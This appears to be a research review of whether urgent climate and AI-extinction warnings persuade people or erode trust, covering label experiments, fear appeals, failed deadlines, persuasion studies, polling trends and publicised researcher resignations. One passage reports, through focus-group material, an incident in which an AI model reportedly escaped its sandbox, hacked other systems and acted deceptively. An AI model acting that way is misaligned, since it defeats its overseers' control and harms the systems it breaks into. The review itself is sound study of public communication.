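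Readers found news that used the term "climate emergency" less credible and less newsworthy than news that used "climate change". Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) describes the loss of credibility as small, and it applied to the news, not to climate scientists. The readers saw only a few short posts, so the result can't show what years of such language would do.

Feldman told Grist that people may no longer notice the stronger terms because they have become so common, which would fit both bleaching and habituation. But in a 2013 pilot study, when "climate crisis" was much rarer, college students who read about the "climate crisis" reported less concern than students who read about "climate disruption", "global warming" or "climate change". This suggests that the term didn't raise concern even before it became common, though one small study of students is weak evidence.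 The simplest explanation may be that most people had already decided how serious climate change was, so a new name for it didn't change their minds.

Larger experiments also found that stronger terms had little effect. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu, 2024) reports two experiments, one across 63 countries and one in the United States, that tested ten terms, including "global boiling", on 6,132 people in total. About 74% of people in the international experiment and 57% in the American one were willing to take action, and the choice of term made no difference. In the American experiment, it also had no effect on concern or on support for policies such as carbon taxes (Young, 2025, *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action*).

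Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, surveyed 5,137 Americans, using one of five terms with each person. According to Grist, around 70% said they were concerned when the term was "climate change" or "global warming", compared with 65% for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" and 48% for "climate justice". The emergency terms did not make the problem seem more urgent either. Bruine de Bruin thinks people worry less about terms they don't know, whereas Feldman had suggested that people know the stronger terms too well. Neither experiment can determine which explanation is right.

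Putting the term in the question also makes the answers harder to interpret. Someone who worries about climate change but dislikes the phrase "climate emergency" might say they are not concerned about the "climate emergency". The gap of five percentage points could therefore come from some people rejecting the phrase, even if the phrase made no one less worried.

The best-known evidence of a backlash has the same problem. In *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, Hung and Bayrak (2020) surveyed 1,892 people in Taiwan by telephone in 2019, asking half about "climate change" and half about the "climate crisis". None of the 13 questions showed a significant difference overall. But when the researchers split the sample by gender, age, education and worldview, men reported talking less often with family and friends about the "climate crisis" than about "climate change". Hearing a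 phrase during the survey can't have changed how often these men had talked about the subject beforehand. More likely, some of them did not think of those conversations as being about a crisis.

Some of the other differences may be due to chance. Hung and Bayrak made 130 comparisons (13 questions in each of ten subgroups) and found eight significant differences. At the usual 5% level, six or seven would be expected even if the label had no effect. Two of the eight came from a group of fewer than 60 people with individualistic values, and two went in the opposite direction, with women more willing to act against the "climate crisis" and people with fatalistic values more worried about it.

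All these experiments changed only the name of the problem. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Geiger, 2024) also gave people evidence for the stronger word. One message told participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Another added that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis, a figure from a survey of authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Across 10,527 people, the first message corrected many people's underestimates of the consensus and slightly increased belief in climate change. Adding the crisis figure made the message neither more nor less effective.

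One likely reason is that people already had a fairly accurate idea of the agreement on a crisis, so they had little to learn from the figure. Before reading anything, they underestimated that agreement by only about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 points for the agreement that humans are changing the climate.

### A more frightening story

Changing what a message says about the danger has had larger effects than changing the label, though not always the intended ones. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, the best-known warning against gloomy messages, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that dire climate news threatens people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by denying the news.

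The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment in which 97 Berkeley students read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing that global warming exists. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes a second experiment, in which 45 people online began by unscrambling sentences meant to influence how just they thought the world was. Both experiments supported the theory that dire warnings can backfire.

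*The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of a message, one with solutions and one without, and describes both as dire. Among people who strongly believed in a just world, the version with solutions reduced scepticism and the version without them increased it. People with a weak belief in a just world did not react this way. People often cite the paper as proof that alarm backfires, but its result is narrower, because the experiments mainly compared alarm with solutions to alarm without them.

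The original studies were also very small. Willer, Feinberg and colleagues called their own studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many. The proposal contains no new results, so the backlash is still only a plausible hypothesis.

A much larger test gave mixed results. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message, meant to arouse negative emotions, told readers that if they feared only melting glaciers and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" (as reprinted by Resilience). A control group read a literary passage.

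The frightening message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than anything else tested. It worked even on many people who doubted climate change. However, the post they could share contained a practical tip rather than the frightening message. It said that leaving meat and dairy out of two out of three meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%.

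Participants could also do some tedious work to have real trees planted. They searched pages of numbers for ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page, up to eight, paid for a tree. People who had read the frightening message appeared to complete fewer pages than the control group, but this is poor evidence that fear makes people less willing to work. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation also seemed to reduce planting, even though it had increased support for climate policy more than any other exercise. The exercises that seemed to reduce planting were the ones that took the longest, so participants may simply have run out of time or patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues still found that some exercises reduced planting after they adjusted for length.

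More worryingly, the frightening message seemed to reduce support for climate policy among doubters, whose prior belief in climate change the researchers estimated at below about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. These participants were a minority, since the average was about 86, but they were also the people campaigners most needed to persuade. A test of the whole population could easily miss this kind of damage.

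A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. According to a common account, a frightened person can try to reduce either the danger or the fear. If they can feasibly do something about the danger, doing it helps with both. If they can't, they can still reduce the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. A frightening warning that offers no feasible action could therefore damage the speaker's credibility even if it is entirely accurate.

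The climate experiments partly fit this account. The New Statesman (2021) reported that in Feldman and Hart's study, news about the effects of climate change made people more afraid and less confident that anyone could do much about it. Stories about action made people more hopeful, and people found stories about solutions more credible. But neither hope nor fear reliably leads people to act, according to Grist.

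Short messages of any kind also seem to achieve little. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) tested the ten messaging strategies that researchers cite most often on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. Making a warning more or less alarming would probably have effects of about this size, at least after a single reading.

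### Predictions that expired

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed, and all 48 predictions were wrong. Fischbeck said another problem was that "so many of them never admitted to any uncertainty about the date" (reprinted in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, Michie, 2021).

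Rode and Fischbeck's count of 48 failures out of 48 forecasts reflects less badly on climate science than it seems to. They included only apocalyptic forecasts, and if one had come true, people would probably not have been in a position to do such a study. The count also includes forecasts by non-scientists and leaves out the many ordinary predictions of rising temperatures. Rode and Fischbeck did not measure whether the failed forecasts reduced trust in scientists.

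Perhaps more importantly, the study also found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, but that forecasts mentioning it had a smaller presence online, possibly in part because they were duller in other ways. Still, people who follow the climate debate online will mostly see the confident predictions. When those predictions fail, these readers may blame scientists for dates that most scientists would never have given.

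Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions with stated uncertainties, so that the public can learn how accurate they are before judging the large ones. This seems sensible, but it would not stop others from making the confident predictions that get attention.

### Where "12 years" came from

In October 2018 the IPCC concluded that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at the current rate. News headlines presented the nearer end of that range as the time left to avoid catastrophe, and activists began to say that, according to science, the world had only 12 years.

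Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, traced how the deadline emerged. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without defining the word. They later settled on a temperature limit. Scientists then worked out how much carbon dioxide people could still emit before reaching it, and finally how long that would take at current rates. Each step made the danger easier to grasp, but the last one made a gradual process look like it had a sudden threshold, even though a world at 1.51°C is not very different from one at 1.49°C.

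Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, called the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". It may also have been useful. Asayama and colleagues themselves write that the headlines sparked school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's protests and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. These events had other causes too, but if the deadline helped bring them about, it was far more persuasive than any of the messages in the experiments.

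Their case against deadlines rests on several predictions. One is that politicians may find it easier to extend a deadline than to meet it. Politicians could let the temperature exceed 1.5°C for a while and promise to bring it down later, or they could cool the planet artificially by reflecting sunlight, which would hold down the temperature without reducing emissions. Either approach would let them say they had met the target.

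Another fear was that emergency declarations could serve to justify authoritarian government. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* cites a study of 300 declarations by local governments, which found that they signalled changes in ordinary planning and policy. The study did not find that councils had claimed exceptional powers. This is only partly reassuring, because national governments have far more emergency powers to abuse than local councils do.

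Asayama and colleagues argue that the public will lose faith in climate science when the expected disaster does not come, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. This prediction matters most for credibility, but they do not measure it, and could not have done so in 2019 because the 12 years run until 2030. People who understood the slogan to mean that warming could reach 1.5°C by then may well decide that it was right, while those who took it to mean that civilisation had 12 years left will probably call it a false alarm. The same temperature record could therefore make scientists more credible to the first group and less credible to the second.

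Unlike a predicted disaster, a deadline for action also creates a problem when the world misses it. The people who set it can say it is too late, which gives everyone a reason to give up, or they can set another, which makes the first look like a bluff. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in Nature that if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level, the temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discussed what to do now that the date had come. By then activists were already using 2030. The two dates referred to different things, but anyone who remembered both as "the time we have left" would have seen the deadline move by ten years.

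### Did people stop trusting climate scientists?

A fall in trust or concern after 2018 would not by itself show that emergency language was the cause. Feinberg and Willer began their work because belief in global warming had already stalled or fallen in the United States and other countries by 2011, years before "climate emergency" became common. Concern had also declined after the 2008 recession. A fall in the 2020s could have similar causes, or come from political leaders who attack climate science for their own reasons.

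Evensen and colleagues found that British people were no more likely to call the media too alarmist in June 2020 than in April 2019. Between those dates, parliament declared a climate emergency and activists kept repeating the 12-year deadline, so the finding is a fairly direct check on one part of the worry that urgent warnings lose credibility. But the period was short and the pandemic took up much of it, so the comparison could have missed slower damage.

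The later study by Vlasceanu and colleagues also shows no sign of a general collapse. Belief in climate change averaged about 86 out of 100 and varied very little between countries, and support for climate policies averaged about 72. Most participants came from online survey panels that did not always match the population. The figures also measure belief in the problem rather than trust in the people who describe it, and someone may accept that the climate is changing but still think that scientists exaggerate.

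The experiments on labels can't show whether long exposure to emergency language has eroded trust in scientists. They compare people who have just read "climate emergency" with people who have just read "climate change", but by 2021 both groups had been hearing emergency language for years. If it had made everyone somewhat more cynical, the experiments would show no difference between the groups. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to follow the same people over many years and record how much emergency language each person encountered and how much they trusted scientists.

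Researchers have begun to look for ways to strengthen that trust. *Preregistration*, a plan for testing 20 messages about climate scientists in the United States, cites a study in which people credited scientists with more expertise when the scientists presented both sides of an argument. This suggests that a scientist who admits the case against a warning may gain credibility, though it does not show that emergency language had reduced trust.

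### Where AI is different

Most people had an opinion about climate change before anyone used stronger terms for it. Fewer have a settled view of whether AI could cause extinction, so people may learn more from strong language about AI, but it may also do more damage if it sounds absurd. Geiger's messages were more effective among people who had not heard them before, which is some reason to expect larger effects for AI than in the climate experiments.

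People who write about climate change can also describe many feasible actions. Grist cites a mayor in Indiana who built 140 roundabouts, partly to cut emissions from cars waiting at traffic lights. People who write about superintelligence can describe a bill or treaty that does not yet exist, but they have hardly any finished examples. If fear without a feasible action makes people look for reasons to dismiss a warning, AI warnings are more vulnerable to this than climate warnings.

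When a climate deadline passes, people can still see the problem getting worse. About half of Americans say they have personally experienced the effects of global warming, so they still have reason to believe the general warning after a prediction of catastrophe fails. Harm from today's AI systems gives much weaker support to a warning of extinction, because dangerous advice from a chatbot is a different kind of harm, whereas a hotter summer is a mild case of the warming that was predicted.

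Climate science also has the IPCC, which can tell the public when a slogan goes beyond the evidence. Asayama and colleagues criticized it for staying silent about the 12-year deadline and urged it to speak up. AI researchers have no comparable body to speak for them, so if one of them publicly corrects an exaggerated date, many listeners will take the correction as just another expert's opinion.

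## Do extinction messages persuade people about AI?

Reading that AI could cause a catastrophe makes people somewhat more inclined to believe it, at least for a few minutes. The best evidence is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

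Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. A dagger marks differences that were still significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
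| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point, but they did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. The drop of 0.42 in the second study was close to significant, but the third study, with 60% more participants, found no similar drop. This is good evidence against the claim that such headlines distract readers from present harms. Lawmakers have limited time and could still neglect those harms even if voters do not.

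People rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. This is hard to understand if they were imagining the end of humanity, so some may have pictured something much milder.

Longer texts can also change people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons "with the clock ticking". Afterward, they rated AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI.

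The result for society is the most reliable, because people answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers used different questions the second time, which could have created an apparent change or hidden a real one. The data on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. This makes a change almost certain, but not necessarily a large one.

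Hou and colleagues collected their data between January and May 2026, about three years after the extinction statement. So alarming articles about AI could still affect the public, though we can't tell whether the same articles would have had more effect in 2023.

### Why some studies report larger changes

One of the earliest studies found a much bigger effect. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, 500 American and Dutch participants in 2023 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then estimated it again after seeing a video or article about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. One of the videos featured Elon Musk and had "LAST WARNING" in its title.

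The study had no control group, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with the arguments. People who have just watched a warning about AI can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some may give it. Others may give a different number the second time because they were unsure of the first.

The Observatory also measured awareness by asking people to list possible causes of extinction. It counted an effect if AI moved up someone's list or newly appeared on it, and no effect if AI stayed in place or moved down. By this measure, the videos and articles raised awareness in 40% of people on average, but random changes in people's answers would also have produced some apparent increases.

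AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 poll in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked people for their p(doom) before and after reading one argument. Their definition of doom included humanity being "substantially disempowered". In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Counting only the increases would overstate how persuasive the arguments were.

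Grace and Young also included a fake argument. They introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst of the eleven arguments at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. If people find an irrelevant argument compelling, their ratings of real arguments are weak evidence of how persuasive those arguments are.

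Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reported an even more impressive figure from a pilot study. After reading a short text about AI risk, 79 of 100 participants said they were more concerned. But Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand, and 20 of them were his friends and family. The question offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one option for "less concerned". Someone who had been worried for years could have chosen "much more concerned" to show how strongly they felt.

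The audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026 gave by far the highest estimates of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Of about 180 audience members, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

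The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. It is also unsurprising that people who spent an evening on a book with that title started with high estimates. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%.

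### What happens when people also hear the other side

In their first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, although many of those who lowered them said the argument was fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so this is only suggestive. But people often hear about AI risk from articles that quote a sceptic, so experiments that leave out counterarguments may well overstate how much a warning persuades them.

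At Harvard, the moderator, Greg Kestin, raised counterarguments for much of a 35-minute conversation, and estimates still went up. One difference is that Soares was there to answer him. People who had chosen to hear Soares may also have been more willing to accept his answers. A useful study would test warnings with no counterarguments, with counterarguments alone, and with counterarguments followed by replies, because speakers can decide whether to include replies but can't stop others from disagreeing.

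The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll, which is a bad sign for campaigns that rely on lists of famous signatories. But the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and participants' median estimate before reading anything was already 11%, with an average of 24%. One reader of the poll suggested that people had moved toward the experts' lower number, which would be sensible and would mean that they had trusted the experts. In Wilson's pilot, a text about experts' concerns did about as well as the other texts.

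A message's persuasiveness may also depend on which experts it cites. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to a message as they heard it. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

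Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. The second script used this story instead of quotes from the company heads. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

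This fits the idea that people respond to evidence more than to emphasis. Listeners learn something about the danger from an AI system escaping its containment that they don't learn from another warning from Altman. But the second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious can't separate the incident's effect from the effects of these changes, and focus groups are too small to estimate how the public would react.

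Engagious recommends a message that starts with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face incident, future catastrophes, and finally regulation. This order seems reasonable because people already worry about the problems that come first. But the firm did not report testing the same material in a different order, so the second script's success is not evidence that the order matters.

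### Believing a warning and acting on it

These studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. Someone may believe AI could kill everyone but care more about rent, or may care a great deal but do nothing. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

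The study most critical of extinction messages, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), measured what people thought would make them act. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

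Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Extinction messages ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their method can't establish this because it only compares messages with each other. One theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. The study had no group that saw no message, and it did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. The results are still useful to a campaigner who has time for only one message and wants the one people prefer.

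Even the winning theme, jobs, might lead people to retrain rather than take political action. In focus groups the paper describes, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people dismiss extinction messages partly to avoid thinking about their own death. This explanation resembles research on fear appeals in climate communication, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for it in the case of AI. Their survey did not ask people why they passed over a message. People might have believed the extinction messages but thought a petition was too weak a response to the threat.

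This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's results. A headline can slightly raise someone's estimate of the risk without making extinction their main concern. The jobs message might win every comparison in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey and still not change what people believe about extinction.

People may also support regulation without believing in catastrophe. In Engagious' first round, participants backed six proposals regardless of whether they worried about catastrophic risks. The firm's recommended proposals include government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. None of these would require companies to stop developing more capable AI. A ban on superintelligence, like the one Bernie Sanders wants, would mean giving up much more, so people would probably need to believe more strongly in the danger to support it.

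### Stronger wording and nearer dates

The closest thing to a test of deadlines in AI warnings is about jobs rather than extinction. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or a text predicting job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, and did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Compared with no forecast, the three forecasts together raised concern about unemployment but did not change which policies people supported.

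Of the forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says the researchers thought people might have found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. If so, a near date could reduce a speaker's credibility long before the date passes. But the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The results also do not show that the 2060 forecast raised worry more than the other two, because the differences between the three could be due to chance.

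This may not apply to extinction. People can picture losing a job and may already have a view on how safe theirs is. Many have never thought about when AI might kill everyone, so a date could influence them more or make the claim sound absurd.

In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, varying the wording but keeping the content nearly the same. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and others did not. This difference had little or no effect on views about AI, whereas the articles about catastrophe did change some views. Similarly, in the climate experiments, new labels for the same problem had very little effect. The experiment by Hou and colleagues is only indirect evidence about urgency language, because describing AI in human terms does not necessarily make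 it sound more dangerous.

Comparing AI to other threats could also strengthen a warning. The 2023 statement, for example, listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, either because people care strongly about the other threats or because the comparison does not seem credible. But it notes that people's comments did not clearly show this. An experiment could easily settle the question by giving some people the statement without the comparison.

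### The missing test of repeated warnings

None of these experiments gave the same people a series of warnings about AI, and no experiment published by late 2026 appears to have done so. Each took place in a single session, so none can show whether warnings lose credibility over months or years. Hou and colleagues say that gradual, continued exposure might have effects their study could not detect.

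The Harvard survey offers a little evidence on whether these messages persuade people, because it included a question about how much respondents had already heard of the argument that AI could cause extinction. The table leaves out the one respondent who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
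| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already knew the argument well changed their minds less. This could be habituation, but it could also be a rational response to an argument that contained little new to them. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Before the event, people who had heard the argument many times gave similar estimates to people who had rarely heard it, so familiarity had not obviously made them more sceptical. But anyone tired of the subject probably would not have attended.

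To test for erosion directly, researchers could send people one short news item a week for six months, assigning them at random to one of four groups:

- The first group would read nothing about AI.
- The second would read warnings of constant strength from one named scientist.
- The third would read warnings with the same facts, but the wording would rise from "serious risk" to "extinction" and then "emergency".
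- The fourth would read the same escalating words along with new evidence that justified them.

At the end, everyone would read one more warning from the same scientist. Half of each group would see strong new evidence in it, and the other half weak evidence. The researchers would then ask how competent and sincere the scientist seemed, how likely people thought extinction was, and how important they considered it compared with other issues. They could also offer people a chance to donate part of their payment or write to a representative, and count how many did.

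A smaller reaction to the last warning would not by itself show erosion. Suppose the last warning raised the average estimate from 10% to 15% in the group that had read nothing about AI, and from 16% to 17% in the group that had read constant warnings. The second group's estimate rose less but ended higher, so the earlier warnings would have worked. A final estimate below 15% in the second group, or less trust in the scientist, would be evidence of harm. If people who had read escalating warnings could no longer tell strong evidence from weak, the warnings would have become less informative to them, even if they still found the scientist sincere.

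The study would need a large but feasible sample. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. That difference is half the size of the cry-wolf effect in the British game about extreme weather. If a third of participants dropped out, researchers would have to recruit about 9,400 in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Comparing reactions to strong and weak evidence would take more people.

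Dropouts would bias the results as well as shrink the sample. The people most tired of the warnings would be the most likely to quit, so the responses of those who stayed would make the warnings look less tiresome than they were. The researchers should treat quitting as an outcome and compare how many people left each group.

They would also have trouble finding people who had not already heard the warnings. The group that read nothing about AI in the study would still see news about it elsewhere, so the experiment could measure only the effect of additional warnings. Like the climate experiments on labels, it would miss any damage earlier warnings had already done to everyone.

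## Has the public stopped believing warnings about AI?

Pollsters who repeated a question for several years found that Americans at first worried less about AI ending the human race as the warnings went on. By the spring of 2026, however, about as many were worried about this as in the spring of 2023.

### Worry fell and then recovered

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows how many were very or somewhat concerned.

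| Date | Concerned |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023, first poll | 46% |
| April 2023, second poll | 46% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| April 2026 | 45% |

MarketingProfs reported the low point in December 2024. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose by six points in the three months to June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found it slightly higher still in April 2026. The first poll had 20,810 respondents and most of the others had about 1,000 to 1,100, which gives them a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. The ten-point fall and nine-point recovery are too large to be explained by chance, but the one-point gap between 2023 and 2026 is within the margin of error.

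The 2023 figure could have been artificially high. YouGov ran the first poll soon after the pause letter and, just before asking about extinction, told people that the letter's signers feared "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll asked about AI before mentioning the letter, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was the same, so the order of the questions probably does not explain the later fall. But the letter was still recent news during both polls, and people may have worried less in 2024 because they were hearing less about the danger.

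The fall also fits the argument that the 2023 warnings came too early, because people had used AI for a year or two and nothing near extinction had happened. But if that was why they worried less, they should have worried even less in 2026, after three years without a catastrophe, and they didn't. If the lack of a catastrophe did reduce worry, something else must have outweighed it.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. But the two pollsters were not necessarily measuring the same attitude. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people 65 and over. Yet only 30% of young adults told Gallup that year that AI did more harm than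 good, compared with 40% of Americans overall. They seem to have rather liked existing AI despite their fears about its future. By 2026, 47% of young adults said it did more harm than good.

Concern among liberals and conservatives has also diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If three years of warnings had simply worn people out, both groups should have become clearly less worried, and neither did.

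It is less clear why conservatives, unlike liberals, did not become more worried. They may have come to associate the warnings with demands for regulation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that President Trump opposed slowing down AI because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Conservatives may also have distrusted the people giving the warnings. In Engagious' focus groups, they were unmoved by warnings from the heads of AI companies, but many took the danger seriously after hearing about the Hugging Face incident.

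### What people mean by "concerned"

The 45% who were concerned in April 2026 did not necessarily expect AI to kill everyone, since people may be concerned about something because they think it likely or only because it would be terrible. In the second poll of April 2023, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and 25% about an alien invasion doing so. AI came fifth of the nine threats. About 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years from any cause, which is hard to reconcile with how most people live.

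Naming a threat also seems to make people worry about it. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons alone. In early 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That is close to the figure for AI, so some of the worry about AI may be a general unease about technology.

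These problems affect the level of concern more than the trend, because YouGov kept the wording almost the same. But the trend measures concern about the danger, not trust in the people who warn of it. Someone may have decided in 2024 that the scientists were exaggerating, then become frightened in 2026 by something an AI system did. That person's answers would show concern falling and recovering, even though the scientists never regained that person's trust.

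### Why one resignation reached so many more people

The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best-known sign that the public was still listening to warnings about AI. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's resignation with two earlier ones that researchers had also announced on the social platform X.

| Researcher | Phrase from the post | Views |
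| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the best-known phrase in Leike's post was a complaint about a company's priorities and did not mention anyone dying. Coxon's stronger language may have helped him reach more people, but it can't have been enough on its own, because Sharma's phrase was about as alarming and reached the fewest people.

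The view counts are also less comparable than they look. Sharma's covers only two days. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, said Coxon had reached more than 100 million people, but a view count can't establish that because one person can view a post several times. Most views of Coxon's seven-post thread were of the first post. The statement that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" came in a later post, which had 24.1 million views when it appeared in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That was still about four times as many as Leike's.

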